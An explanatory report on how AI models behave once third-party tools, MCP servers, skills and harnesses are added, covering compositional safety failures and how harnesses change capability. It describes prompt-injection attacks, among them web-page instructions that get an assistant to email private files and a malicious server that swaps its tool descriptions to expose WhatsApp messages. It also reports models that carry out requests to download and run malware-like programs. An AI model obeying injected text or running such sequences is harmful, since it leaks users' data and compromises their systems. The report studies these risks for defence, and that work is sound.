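# Testing how deployed AI models interact with tools and other models they were not released with

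## What can be added to an AI model after its release?

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Training sets the numbers, and after release they don't change until the developer issues a new version. On its own, such a model can only write. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how at work the model proposes a list of steps, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email.

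Products add a harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and carries out its tool calls. A tool is a function outside the model, such as searching the web or sending an email, that the harness runs when the model calls it. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products as they stood at the end of 2025, uses the word more strictly, for systems that need little human oversight, plan towards complex goals, act directly on the outside world and can handle vague instructions.

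Developers ship some tools with their models and can test the two together. An add-on is a tool, plugin, connector, skill or second model that the developer did not ship and that somebody connects later. A configuration is one exact set of model version, harness, add-ons and permissions. Developers test a few configurations before release, but customers then assemble many more, often from parts the developer has never seen. A combination can fail even when each part is safe on its own.

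### Plugins, MCP servers and skills

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Each plugin connected an outside company's service to ChatGPT only. In November 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for programs, called MCP servers, to offer tools to AI applications. The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already included messages for requesting a server's list of tools, calling a tool, and giving notice that the list has changed.

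By May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Anthropic says ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code have adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the protocol's current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

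A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a kind of task. It is mainly a text file in ordinary language. Xiong and Zhang point out in *After the Party* (2026) that a skill may contain little or no program code and still have real effects, because the agent that reads it can run commands and open files. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes public marketplaces for skills as a 2026 development. ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, held 33,399 skills in March 2026 and 65,175 on 22 June. Growth then slowed, and Xiong and Zhang found 68,096 on 14 July.

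The number of add-ons depends on what one counts. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces. After removing duplicates, they had 124,267 MCP servers, whose source code contained about 1.3 million tool specifications. This is the most current count, from October 2026, but many of the servers may not work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random from a registry census and tried to connect to each. 48.8% completed a connection, and 37.5% never started. If the same rate held across Tang and colleagues' collection, which nobody has checked, about 60,000 of their servers would work.

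Counts of skills need even more caution, because a published skill file may have no users. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP, an index of public skill files on the code-sharing site GitHub, listed 1,640,440 of them on 6 June 2026.

### One tool call, step by step

An office worker might put together an assistant with three tools. A file reader opens private documents on the worker's computer, a web reader fetches pages written by strangers, and a mail sender can send anything the assistant has read to any address.

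The web reader comes in two versions. One shows only stored copies of pages, so using it sends nothing to the websites' operators. The other makes live requests, so the website's operator receives the exact address the assistant requested.

Suppose the worker asks this assistant to mail a colleague a summary of a contract. The sequence below follows the current specification of the Model Context Protocol and the account that Tang and colleagues give of a typical agent. (MCP documents call the harness the "host" and the part of it that talks to servers the "client".)

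1. The harness asks each connected server for its tools. The server returns a name for each tool, usually a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The harness puts this material into the model's context, meaning all the text the model has before it when it writes its next words. The worker's request is in the same context.
3. The model writes a request, a short structured text that names the file reader and the document to open. Nothing outside the model has happened yet.
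4. The harness passes the request to the server, which runs the tool. It may ask the worker for consent first. The specification says that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the form of that check to whoever builds the application.
5. The result comes back, in this case as the text of the contract, and the harness adds it to the context.
6. The model reads the longer context and writes again. This time it writes a request to the mail sender, with the summary as the message.

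None of these steps changes the model's weights. An add-on changes behaviour by altering what the model reads, in steps 2 and 5, and what its output can trigger, in step 4. For example, if a model writes "send this file to that address", the sentence is harmless when no email tool is connected, but the file is sent when one is. *SkillCorpus* (2026) describes a growing consensus that treats an agent's capability as a frozen model paired with external skills.

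Skills also work through the context. They tell the agent how to use the tools it already has, so identical skill text can carry different capabilities in different deployments, as Xiong and Zhang note. For example, an instruction to run a script does nothing in a harness that cannot run scripts. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for agents with several skills, in which all installed skills share one running session and the agent has the union of their capabilities.

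An add-on takes up room in the context even if the model never calls it. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found one with 256 tools, each with text for the model to read. Models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows, and in one study that Microsoft cites, performance fell by up to 85% for some models. The results that tools return also take up context. The median tool in the survey returned 98 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but one returned 557,766 on average, more than GPT-5's entire context. These figures describe models of 2025, and the Microsoft researchers expected later ones to cope better.

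A second model can be added in the same way as a tool. The harness or a tool sends it text, and the first model reads the answer like any other tool result. One risk the NSA lists for such systems is that an agent may accept another's output as valid without verifying it.

### Prompt injection

Everything in the context reaches the model as text, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection is text from a third party that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains in a March 2026 blog post on tool annotations that this happens because language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a web page, an email or a calendar entry.

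Suppose the worker asks the office assistant to summarize a web page where a stranger has written a sentence asking AI assistants to email a private document. If the model follows that instruction, it opens the document with the file reader and sends it with the mail sender, and neither tool has malfunctioned. With the live version of the web reader, even an assistant without a mail sender could leak the document, because the web address it requests can include text from the document.

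The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". The MCP project's post adopts his term and mentions a demonstration in which researchers used a calendar event's description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

An attacker can also put the instruction in the add-on itself, because a tool's description enters the context before anyone calls the tool. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted MCP extension for the messaging service WhatsApp. The descriptions of the malicious server's tools were enough to make the application expose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use.

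In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) looked for such attacks outside the laboratory by scanning the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, and found none. The scanner matches known patterns and would miss disguised wording, so the result rules out crude attacks at any measurable rate, but not subtle ones. It also doesn't apply to injection through web pages and email, which requires no add-on.

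### Who can see and test what

Four parties have a hand in the office assistant, and none of them has a full view of it. (The law has its own names for them.)

The model developer knows the model and can test it as deeply as it likes, with its own tools and any add-ons it chooses. But it cannot know which add-ons a customer will connect next month, or what those add-ons will contain by then.

Add-on authors range from individuals to large companies. *@skills* (2026) found official skill collections from Amazon's cloud division AWS (138 skills), Google (92) and the payments company Stripe, alongside those of individuals and of sites that republish other people's work. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools for sending mail through Gmail, some from organisations and some from individuals, last updated between 15 and 480 days earlier. An author can read and test the add-on's own code. But, as Microsoft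 points out, an MCP server has no information about the model or harness at the other end, and it presents the same tools, in the same wording, to every model and harness.

The integrator is whoever joins the model to the add-ons, whether a company building a product, an administrator or an end user. Only the integrator has the whole configuration and can run it from end to end. However, the integrator usually reaches the model over a network and cannot look inside it, or inside any server that runs on someone else's machine. A software company may have staff to test the assembled product, but an integrator can also be an office worker who has installed three add-ons.

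Users see the conversation and any consent requests the harness shows them. They can refuse an action, but they cannot easily tell when a tool has changed. According to the NSA, a server that a user has approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval, and users often do not learn of it.

The AI Agent Index found this division of labour across the 30 products it covers. Most are built on models from a few large developers, with other layers added on top. The Index concludes that the products are hard to evaluate reliably because no single party is clearly responsible for the whole.

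### What a release test covers

A test result describes the configuration that was tested. This mattered less when one company made all the parts. According to Microsoft, the successful agents of 2025 depended on tools and agents that their makers had designed, trained and tested together. When add-ons come from elsewhere, testers often can't tell which parts of the old result still hold without testing the new combination.

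Changing only the model can reverse an outcome. Wang and colleagues gave three Anthropic models the same kind of skills and an explicit request to download a program and run it, a sequence typical of malware. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 trials and completed it in 36, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, compliance was highest with no skills installed, which suggests that the difference came from the models. Testing these skills only with Sonnet would have given a false picture of how Haiku behaves. Similarly, earlier test results may no longer apply when a developer replaces the model in a finished product.

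The current Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to offer different tools to users with different access rights, so two colleagues may use the same assistant with different tools.

Other changes reach users who did not choose them. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the change was silent, in that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Much of this is probably harmless, since any rewritten description counts as a silent change, and Kraishan considers most address changes routine migrations. Still, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and installed applications are not notified of such moves.

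The registry's 72,606 version records also omit the definitions of a server's tools, which matter most for the model, so nobody can tell from the registry that a tool's description or behavior has changed. MCP has a notice for changes to the list of tools, but only 226 of the 1,470 servers in Microsoft's survey declared support for it. Servers also disappear. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that of the internet-facing servers it had confirmed, 41.6% were gone within three days.

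A tool can change without its listing changing. For example, the developer of the office assistant's web reader could switch it from reading stored copies of pages to requesting them live, and keep the same name, description and inputs. The worker would then be using a configuration that nobody has tested, and the harness would have received no notice of the change.

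## Why can parts that are safe alone be unsafe together, and how often does it happen?

A web reader that makes live requests cannot leak private documents when it is an assistant's only add-on, because it has no access to any, but it can once the assistant also has a file reader. This is a compositional failure, an unsafe result that appears only when parts work together. It comes from capability composition, the joining of parts so that the whole can do what no part can do alone. People connect tools to get this effect, so banning composition altogether is not a practical way to prevent these failures.

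### Rules of the form "A and B together give C"

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes such failures with a simple mathematical model. The model consists of a list of a system's capabilities, such as searching a database or booking a flight, and a list of rules of the form "A and B together give C". A rule can have any number of conditions and applies only when the system meets all of them at once.

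The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach from that set. One computes it by applying every rule whose conditions the set meets, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. The process must end if the list of possible capabilities is finite, because every round before the last adds at least one. In Spera's notation, the closure cl(*A*) is the smallest set that contains *A* and the result of every rule whose conditions it satisfies.

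Somebody then marks certain capabilities as forbidden. A set is safe if its closure contains none of them, meaning that no chain of rules leads to a forbidden capability. If the system could reach one, the set is unsafe, even if the system almost never would.

### The office assistant as an example

For the office assistant, the model needs these capabilities:

- reading private documents, which the file reader provides
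- taking in text that strangers wrote, which the web reader provides
- sending data out, which the mail sender provides
- leaking a private document to a stranger, which is forbidden

A system that can read private documents, take in text from strangers and send data out can leak private data. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose the worker connects the file reader and the web reader, but the web reader shows only stored copies of pages. The starting set consists of reading private documents and taking in strangers' text. The rule also requires a way to send data out, so it doesn't apply, and the closure is the same as the starting set. An instruction on a web page could still get the model to open a contract, but the model would have no way to send the contract's text out.

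With the file reader and the mail sender, the assistant can send a contract anywhere, but a stranger has no way to tell it to. It might still email the wrong person by mistake, but that is a different failure and would need its own rule. With the web reader and the mail sender, a stranger may be able to get an email sent, but not one containing a private document. The rule applies only when all three add-ons are present, and the closure then includes the leak. Someone who tested each add-on alone and then every pair would not find the leak.

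The version with live requests needs one more rule, which has a single condition. If the system can make live requests, it can also send data out through the addresses it requests. Now the worker connects only the file reader and the web reader. The first round uses the new rule to add sending data out to the set. All the conditions for a leak then hold, so the second round adds the leak. The third round adds nothing. Two add-ons are enough for a leak because the web reader is both the way in and the way out.

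| Add-ons connected | Web reader shows stored pages | Web reader makes live requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | Safe | Safe |
| File reader and mail sender | Safe | Safe |
| Web reader and mail sender | Safe | Safe |
| File reader and web reader | Safe | Leak possible |
| All three | Leak possible | Leak possible |

Spera calls an unsafe set minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. The only minimal unsafe set of add-ons is all three when the web reader uses stored pages, but just the file reader and the web reader when it makes live requests. Every unsafe configuration contains at least one minimal unsafe set, so an administrator with a complete list of them would know exactly which combinations to avoid. But the list can go out of date. Removing the mail sender would have stopped the leak only until the web reader's author switched it to live requests.

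### What the theorem proves

Spera's central theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof is a single example with three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden and the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. A system with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ reaches nothing new, but a system with both reaches *f*.

Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together only because some rules require more than one condition. If every rule had just one condition, anything reachable from two sets together would already be reachable from one of them, so checking the parts separately would be enough.

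Every part of a safe set is safe, because adding capabilities never shrinks the closure. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) likewise proves that if two skills are safe together, each is safe alone, but skills that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. A vetting tool that examines one skill at a time cannot detect this, because neither skill contains the dangerous combination of capabilities.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents that exchange messages. In its example, each sender only sends its own number, and each receiver does something dangerous only if it receives its own number. Each agent is harmless alone, but a sender and a receiver with the same number are dangerous together.

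This means that no list of approved agents can include both members of every safe pair without also including both members of a dangerous one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, so both belong on the list. Sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so they belong on it too. The list then contains sender 1 and receiver 1, which are dangerous together. A registry could keep every dangerous pair out only by rejecting some agents that are safe with most partners. In the office, that would mean rejecting either file readers or web readers that make live requests, and both are useful.

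### An old result in a new setting

The mathematics here is not new, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians who study such rules have long known that combining two sets of facts can produce consequences that neither set has alone. Security researchers have studied for decades how an attacker can combine small permissions into a large one. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to McCullough, who proved in 1988 that two systems can each have noninterference, a standard confidentiality property, but lose it when connected. Researchers later looked for dangerous pairs of Android apps, and one project covered about 13 million pairs.

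Spera responds that the contribution is applying the idea to AI agents and working out the practical consequences. It does follow that checking components one at a time gives no formal guarantee about the combined system. Spera also claims that better component design cannot fix the problem. Taken literally, that is too strong, because replacing the office assistant's live web reader with one that shows stored pages makes the pair safe. However, only someone who had examined the pair would know that the replacement mattered.

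The closure is also only as accurate as the rules. If nobody realises that a web request can carry data out and writes a rule for it, the calculation will classify the file reader and the live web reader as a safe pair.

The theorem proves that such failures can exist but doesn't show how common they are. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for tool-using models contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Such a step isn't a failure; in Spera's example, a travel assistant can offer a discount package only after it has a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote. Spera notes that the figure does not show that any safety incident occurred.

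### How many pairs of skills have the ingredients for harm?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens in a real marketplace, using a framework called SkillReact. They downloaded 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data over the network, using credentials and starting other programs. They also defined ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities. For example, reading files and sending data over the network make up the pattern "data exfiltration".

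More than half of the skills (869) matched a forbidden pattern on their own. The team set these aside and kept the other 651. In this study, "individually safe" means only that a skill matched none of the ten patterns, so it could still be malicious or badly written in ways the patterns do not cover.

The 651 skills form 211,575 possible pairs. The program pooled the capabilities of the two skills in each pair and looked for the same ten patterns. This amounts to computing a closure with a single round, using the patterns as rules. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. Data exfiltration appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs, mainly because the two capabilities it requires are common. According to the program, 70.5% of all skills could send data out and 45.6% could read files.

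Such a count depends heavily on the choice of patterns. SkillReact does not include a capability for taking in strangers' text, because Wang and colleagues treat that as how an attack arrives. The office assistant's file reader and mail sender would therefore match a forbidden pattern as a pair, although the rule for the office assistant needs a third ingredient.

The 22.25% figure is also much too high as an estimate of real risk, and Wang and colleagues present it only as an upper limit for their scanner. They designed the search to miss as little as possible, so it picks up mentions of a capability as well as the capability itself. For example, the phrase "no API keys needed" can make a skill look as if it uses credentials.

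To estimate how many flags were real, the team sampled 200 hits, 20 for each pattern, where a hit is one pair matching one pattern. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, gave opinions on each hit. A human auditor then decided whether both skills really had the capabilities and whether the harm was plausible. The auditor accepted 9 of 20 hits for privilege escalation, but only 2 of 20 for data exfiltration, the most common pattern. After weighting each pattern by its share of all hits, the team estimated that 18.2% of hits were real (95% confidence interval: 11.3% to 27.4%).

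### From hits to pairs

The 18.2% is a share of the flagged hits. The share of all pairs that are risky is much lower, because most pairs were never flagged and a single flagged pair can produce several hits. For instance, any pair that matches the pattern requiring credentials, file reading and outbound data also matches the patterns for data exfiltration and credential theft, so it produces at least three hits.

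Altogether, the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. If 18.2% of these are real, there are about 14,356 real hits. How many pairs that makes depends on how the real hits are distributed:

- If every real hit belonged to a different pair, there would be 14,356 risky pairs, or 6.78% of the 211,575. The rate cannot be higher than this unless the 18.2% is too low.
- If all the hits on a pair are real or false together, then 18.2% of the flagged pairs are risky. That gives about 8,567 pairs, or 4.05% of the total.

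Wang and colleagues estimate 4.05%, but note that the true figure could be lower because real hits may be concentrated in fewer pairs.

Even at a rate of 4%, someone who picked ten of the 651 skills at random could expect one or two risky pairs among the 45 that ten skills form. People don't pick skills at random, though, and those who choose them for one kind of work may end up with more risky pairs or fewer.

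The audit is the weakest part of the study. There was only one auditor, who saw the two models' verdicts before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 hits, and the auditor upheld their verdict every time. The models may have been right each time, but the auditor may also have relied on their verdicts. A second auditor who didn't see the verdicts would help settle this. The study also covers only pairs, and its 1,520 skills are a small part of the registry. Finally, it assumes that all installed skills share one session with no barriers between them, which is not true of every product.

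### Having the ingredients and using them

A risky pair in SkillReact makes harm possible, but whether harm occurs depends on the model. Wang and colleagues repeated their trials in a cleaner setup with three Anthropic models, asking each to download and run a program. Each model had nine trials across three pairs of skills. Haiku 4.5 downloaded and ran the program in all nine, Opus 4.7 downloaded the program without running it in eight and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Six models from other developers received the same request, and the number of trials in which they fully complied ranged from one to all nine.

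Even the ranking of the models changed between batches. In an earlier batch, the team showed the models short descriptions of capabilities instead of real skill files, and tried several kinds of attack. Sonnet attempted a forbidden action most often in that batch, in 10 of 27 trials, compared with 4 of 27 for Haiku.

These trials do not show that the combination of skills caused the harm. To check this, the team kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills, using the six models from other developers with three runs each:

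| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills at all. If the combination were the cause, it should have been highest with the risky pair. The models complied because they were asked to, and the skills did not visibly contribute. The control did not include any of Anthropic's models, and Wang and colleagues do not assume that the result carries over to Haiku.

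The control is evidence against the idea that a risky pair makes a model more willing to do harm, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model is able to do. In their trials, Anthropic's models all had a command line, which is enough to download and run a program without any skills. In the control, the other models had no tools and could only write a reply. So neither setup could have shown a second add-on supplying a missing ability, as the live web reader does for an assistant that otherwise has no way to send data out.

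The control also shows a limit of Spera's model, in which adding capabilities can never make a system safer. The six AI models complied less often with skills installed than without. A closure cannot represent this because it describes what a system can reach, not what the AI model will do.

A leak from the office assistant would start with prompt injection, where the results are more reassuring. None of the 27 trials with injected instructions in the early batch led to a forbidden action, nor did any of another 17 trials in which the instructions were in a file. But these numbers are small. An attack that works 5% of the time would fail 27 times in a row about a quarter of the time.

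### Testing each part alone and then together

To show that a combination causes a failure, an experimenter has to run the same task with each part alone and then with both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology did this in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), using harnesses that update themselves from experience. After a task, such a harness may store a new memory, rewrite part of its prompt, save a skill or add a tool, and it keeps the change for later tasks.

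They illustrate the problem with a harness that lets a group of people use a list of bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Each change is fine alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account, which nobody decided to do. Neither the example nor the experiments involve an attacker. In the experiments, the team produced the updates with published methods for self-improving agents and did not write any malicious ones.

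All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B. For each user request, the team took two updates to different parts of the harness and ran four configurations:

1. the original harness with neither update
2. the harness with only one of the updates
3. the harness with only the other update
4. the harness with both updates

Everything else stayed the same. A pair of updates was eligible only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was safe and still let the agent do its task. If an update was already unsafe alone, testing it in a pair would not show whether the combination caused the failure. Among eligible pairs, a compositional failure was a safety violation that appeared only with both updates.

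Models can behave differently from run to run, so a violation in the fourth configuration might be a coincidence. The team therefore examined the agent's tool calls and their effects, as well as the safety label, for evidence that the violation depended on both updates. They also fixed the list of pairs before looking at the joint results, so they could not pick out the pairs that failed.

The team then repeated this with three updates at a time, which takes eight configurations. They counted a three-way failure only if the other seven configurations were all safe and the agent could still do its task in them. The tasks came from three existing sets of safety tests for agents.

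| Test set | Updates combined | Combinations run | Eligible | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo | 3 | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.5% |

(It is a coincidence that 18.2% is also the result of the SkillReact audit.)

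This is better evidence that combinations cause failures than anything in SkillReact. The model and the request stayed the same, each update passed its own test, and the violation appeared only when both updates were present. The failures were also ordinary side effects of changes somebody might reasonably accept.

In the three-way failures, as in the office assistant with stored pages, every pair of parts is safe but the full set is not. Testing every pair therefore misses these failures, and the number of larger combinations to test grows very quickly with each new part.

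### Why these are not rates for deployed products

The 14% and 1.5% in the table are the shares of combinations that were unsafe in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and they don't transfer to real products because of how the tests were built. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate how common the failures are in any deployed system.

All 600 AgentDojo pairs came from variations on a single banking task, in which the user asks the agent to calculate a refund. The pairs drew on only 11 updates: one to memory, nine to the prompt and one to the tools. Every pair included the tool update. The 22 failures are therefore not independent, and may be a few interactions observed repeatedly under slightly different wording.

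Agent-SafetyBench has more varied tasks, but only 11 pairs were eligible. Two of the 11 failed, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to about 52%, too wide to show whether such failures are rare or common.

Agent Security Bench is the broadest of the three, with 47 tasks for ten kinds of agent in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The researchers deliberately gave each kind of agent one extra tool that could have serious consequences, such as a tool for shutting down systems, and excluded tasks that might justify using it. A real product might have no such tool, or several.

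The rates also depend on which combinations were eligible. On AgentDojo, the team excluded 443 of the 600 pairs because the original harness or one of the updates failed its own test, so the 14% applies only to pairs in which each update passed on its own. A company that connects add-ons without testing them individually would also have other failures.

A model other than Qwen3-32B could also produce quite different counts from the same updates, since SkillReact's trials found that one model may carry out a request that another refuses. Qwen3-32B dates from 2025 and is small compared with the models behind leading products. A more careful model might refuse the unsafe step, while a more capable one might combine two updates in a way that Qwen3-32B never found.

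Finally, the updates in the Hong Kong experiments came from the harness itself, while add-ons come from strangers with their own purposes. The mechanism is similar, since both change what the model reads and what it can do, but nobody has shown that combinations of add-ons fail as often as combinations of updates. Measuring a rate for deployed products would require a representative sample of the configurations people use, which neither team had, and tests of each configuration's parts separately and together.

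## How much do added tools change what a model can do?

How much harm a configuration can do depends partly on how capable the model is inside it, and the same model can be much more capable in one configuration than in another. The clearest recent measurement comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On launch day, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles, reported that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% on the same test in another.

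### One model, two harnesses

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not simply the share of games Astra solved.

Neither harness gave Astra a search engine or a way to run code. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they differed in what Astra could keep from one move to the next:

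- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form the tester cannot read. The other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

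OpenAI had already tried both features on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, ARC Prize's official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages too. Turning on the two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra point the same way at every level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

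| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize scores a single run at each setting, so the small differences in the right-hand column probably mean little. In the top row, where reasoning was off, Astra still gained more than 60 percentage points, even though there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the harness handles the rest of the conversation, but this is a guess because ARC Prize reports no run with only one of the two features. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 against $26,098.

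ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons because it is the same for every developer. If each model ran with its own developer's features, a higher score could come from a better model or from better features. ARC Prize also thinks an AI with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra alongside 7.8% for Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on that harness against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web had itself published the mismatched pair without the caveat.

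The Standard score is better for ranking models, but the higher score is more useful to someone assessing risk. The features behind it are documented, and any software developer who uses Astra can turn them on. A tester with only the Standard result would have badly underestimated how well customers could get Astra to play these games. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

### The same model with and without tools

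Adding actual tools can have an even larger effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on pre-release tests, includes Chartography, a test of 100 tasks that involve reading specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses. In one condition the model had only the image, and in the other it also had an image-cropping tool and an isolated computer with the image file and standard software libraries. Both conditions used maximum reasoning effort.

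| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

The tools more than doubled every score. By comparison, Fable 5.1 scored six points higher than Fable 5 when neither had tools. With tools, the weakest of the three models scored almost twice as high as the strongest did without them. The tools also narrowed the gap between those two models from 13 points to about three, so a ranking of models without tools is a poor predictor of how they compare with them.

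In the same system card, tools made almost no difference on ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics problems taken from recent papers. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. The test had 49 problems with four attempts at each, so the gain was five more correct answers out of 196, which could be chance. Mythos 5.1 could already solve most of the problems without tools, which left little room for improvement.

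Comparisons on dangerous tasks matter more for safety but are harder to find. In one from cybersecurity, the consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) had 18 American and Chinese models try to break into a live corporate network unaided and scored how far each got. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the firm then gave an attack harness to a model it had ranked 15th, which matched the leader. Booz Allen concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk.

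This result is striking, but it concerns only one model. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in alarming findings because it sells cybersecurity services. And the harness was built for attacks, whereas ordinary add-ons, such as a calendar connector, might not help an attacker.

Anthropic asked experts in biology and chemistry to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards. The participants generally also had web search and research tools. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helped, the biology experts gave a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Including the tools makes sense, since a real attacker would have web search too. But the rating covers the model and the tools together, and separating their effects would require a second exercise without the tools.

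### How OpenAI tested GPT-4 with chemistry tools

Developers were already testing models with outside tools in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how a red teamer (an expert whom a developer asks to look for dangerous uses of a model) connected GPT-4 to tools for searching scientific papers, looking up molecules and checking what chemical suppliers sell. GPT-4 used the tools in sequence to find chemicals that were similar to a leukaemia drug and available to buy. The drug was chosen because it was harmless to publish, but OpenAI warned that the same process could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

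The experiment showed that these tools let GPT-4 do something it could not do alone, since a model without a connection to suppliers cannot check their stock. But it was a demonstration and did not measure a success rate. It also didn't show how much GPT-4 contributed, which would require testing a chemist who had the same tools but not GPT-4. Finding a chemical for sale is far from making or using a weapon, and the experiment did not cover the laboratory work.

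The red teaming of GPT-4 also could not cover tools that came later. ChatGPT plugins arrived in the same month as GPT-4 and added services that no red teamer had tried with the model.

### Measuring a tool's effect in training compute

A 40-point gain on a chart test is hard to compare with a 40-point gain on a hacking test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposes a common unit called compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the tool.

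Let *s*(*C*) be the score of a model trained with an amount of computing power *C*, and *t*(*C*) the score of the same model with the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is the number *g* for which

*s*(*g* × *C*) = *t*(*C*).

Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 60% with a calculator. If another model trained with ten times as much computing power scores 60% without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 10.

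Davidson and colleagues applied the idea to other researchers' published results on tools, prompting methods and other improvements that developers can make after the main training. They estimated that most of these improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The estimates cover only models from 2023 and earlier, and the team ran no new experiments.

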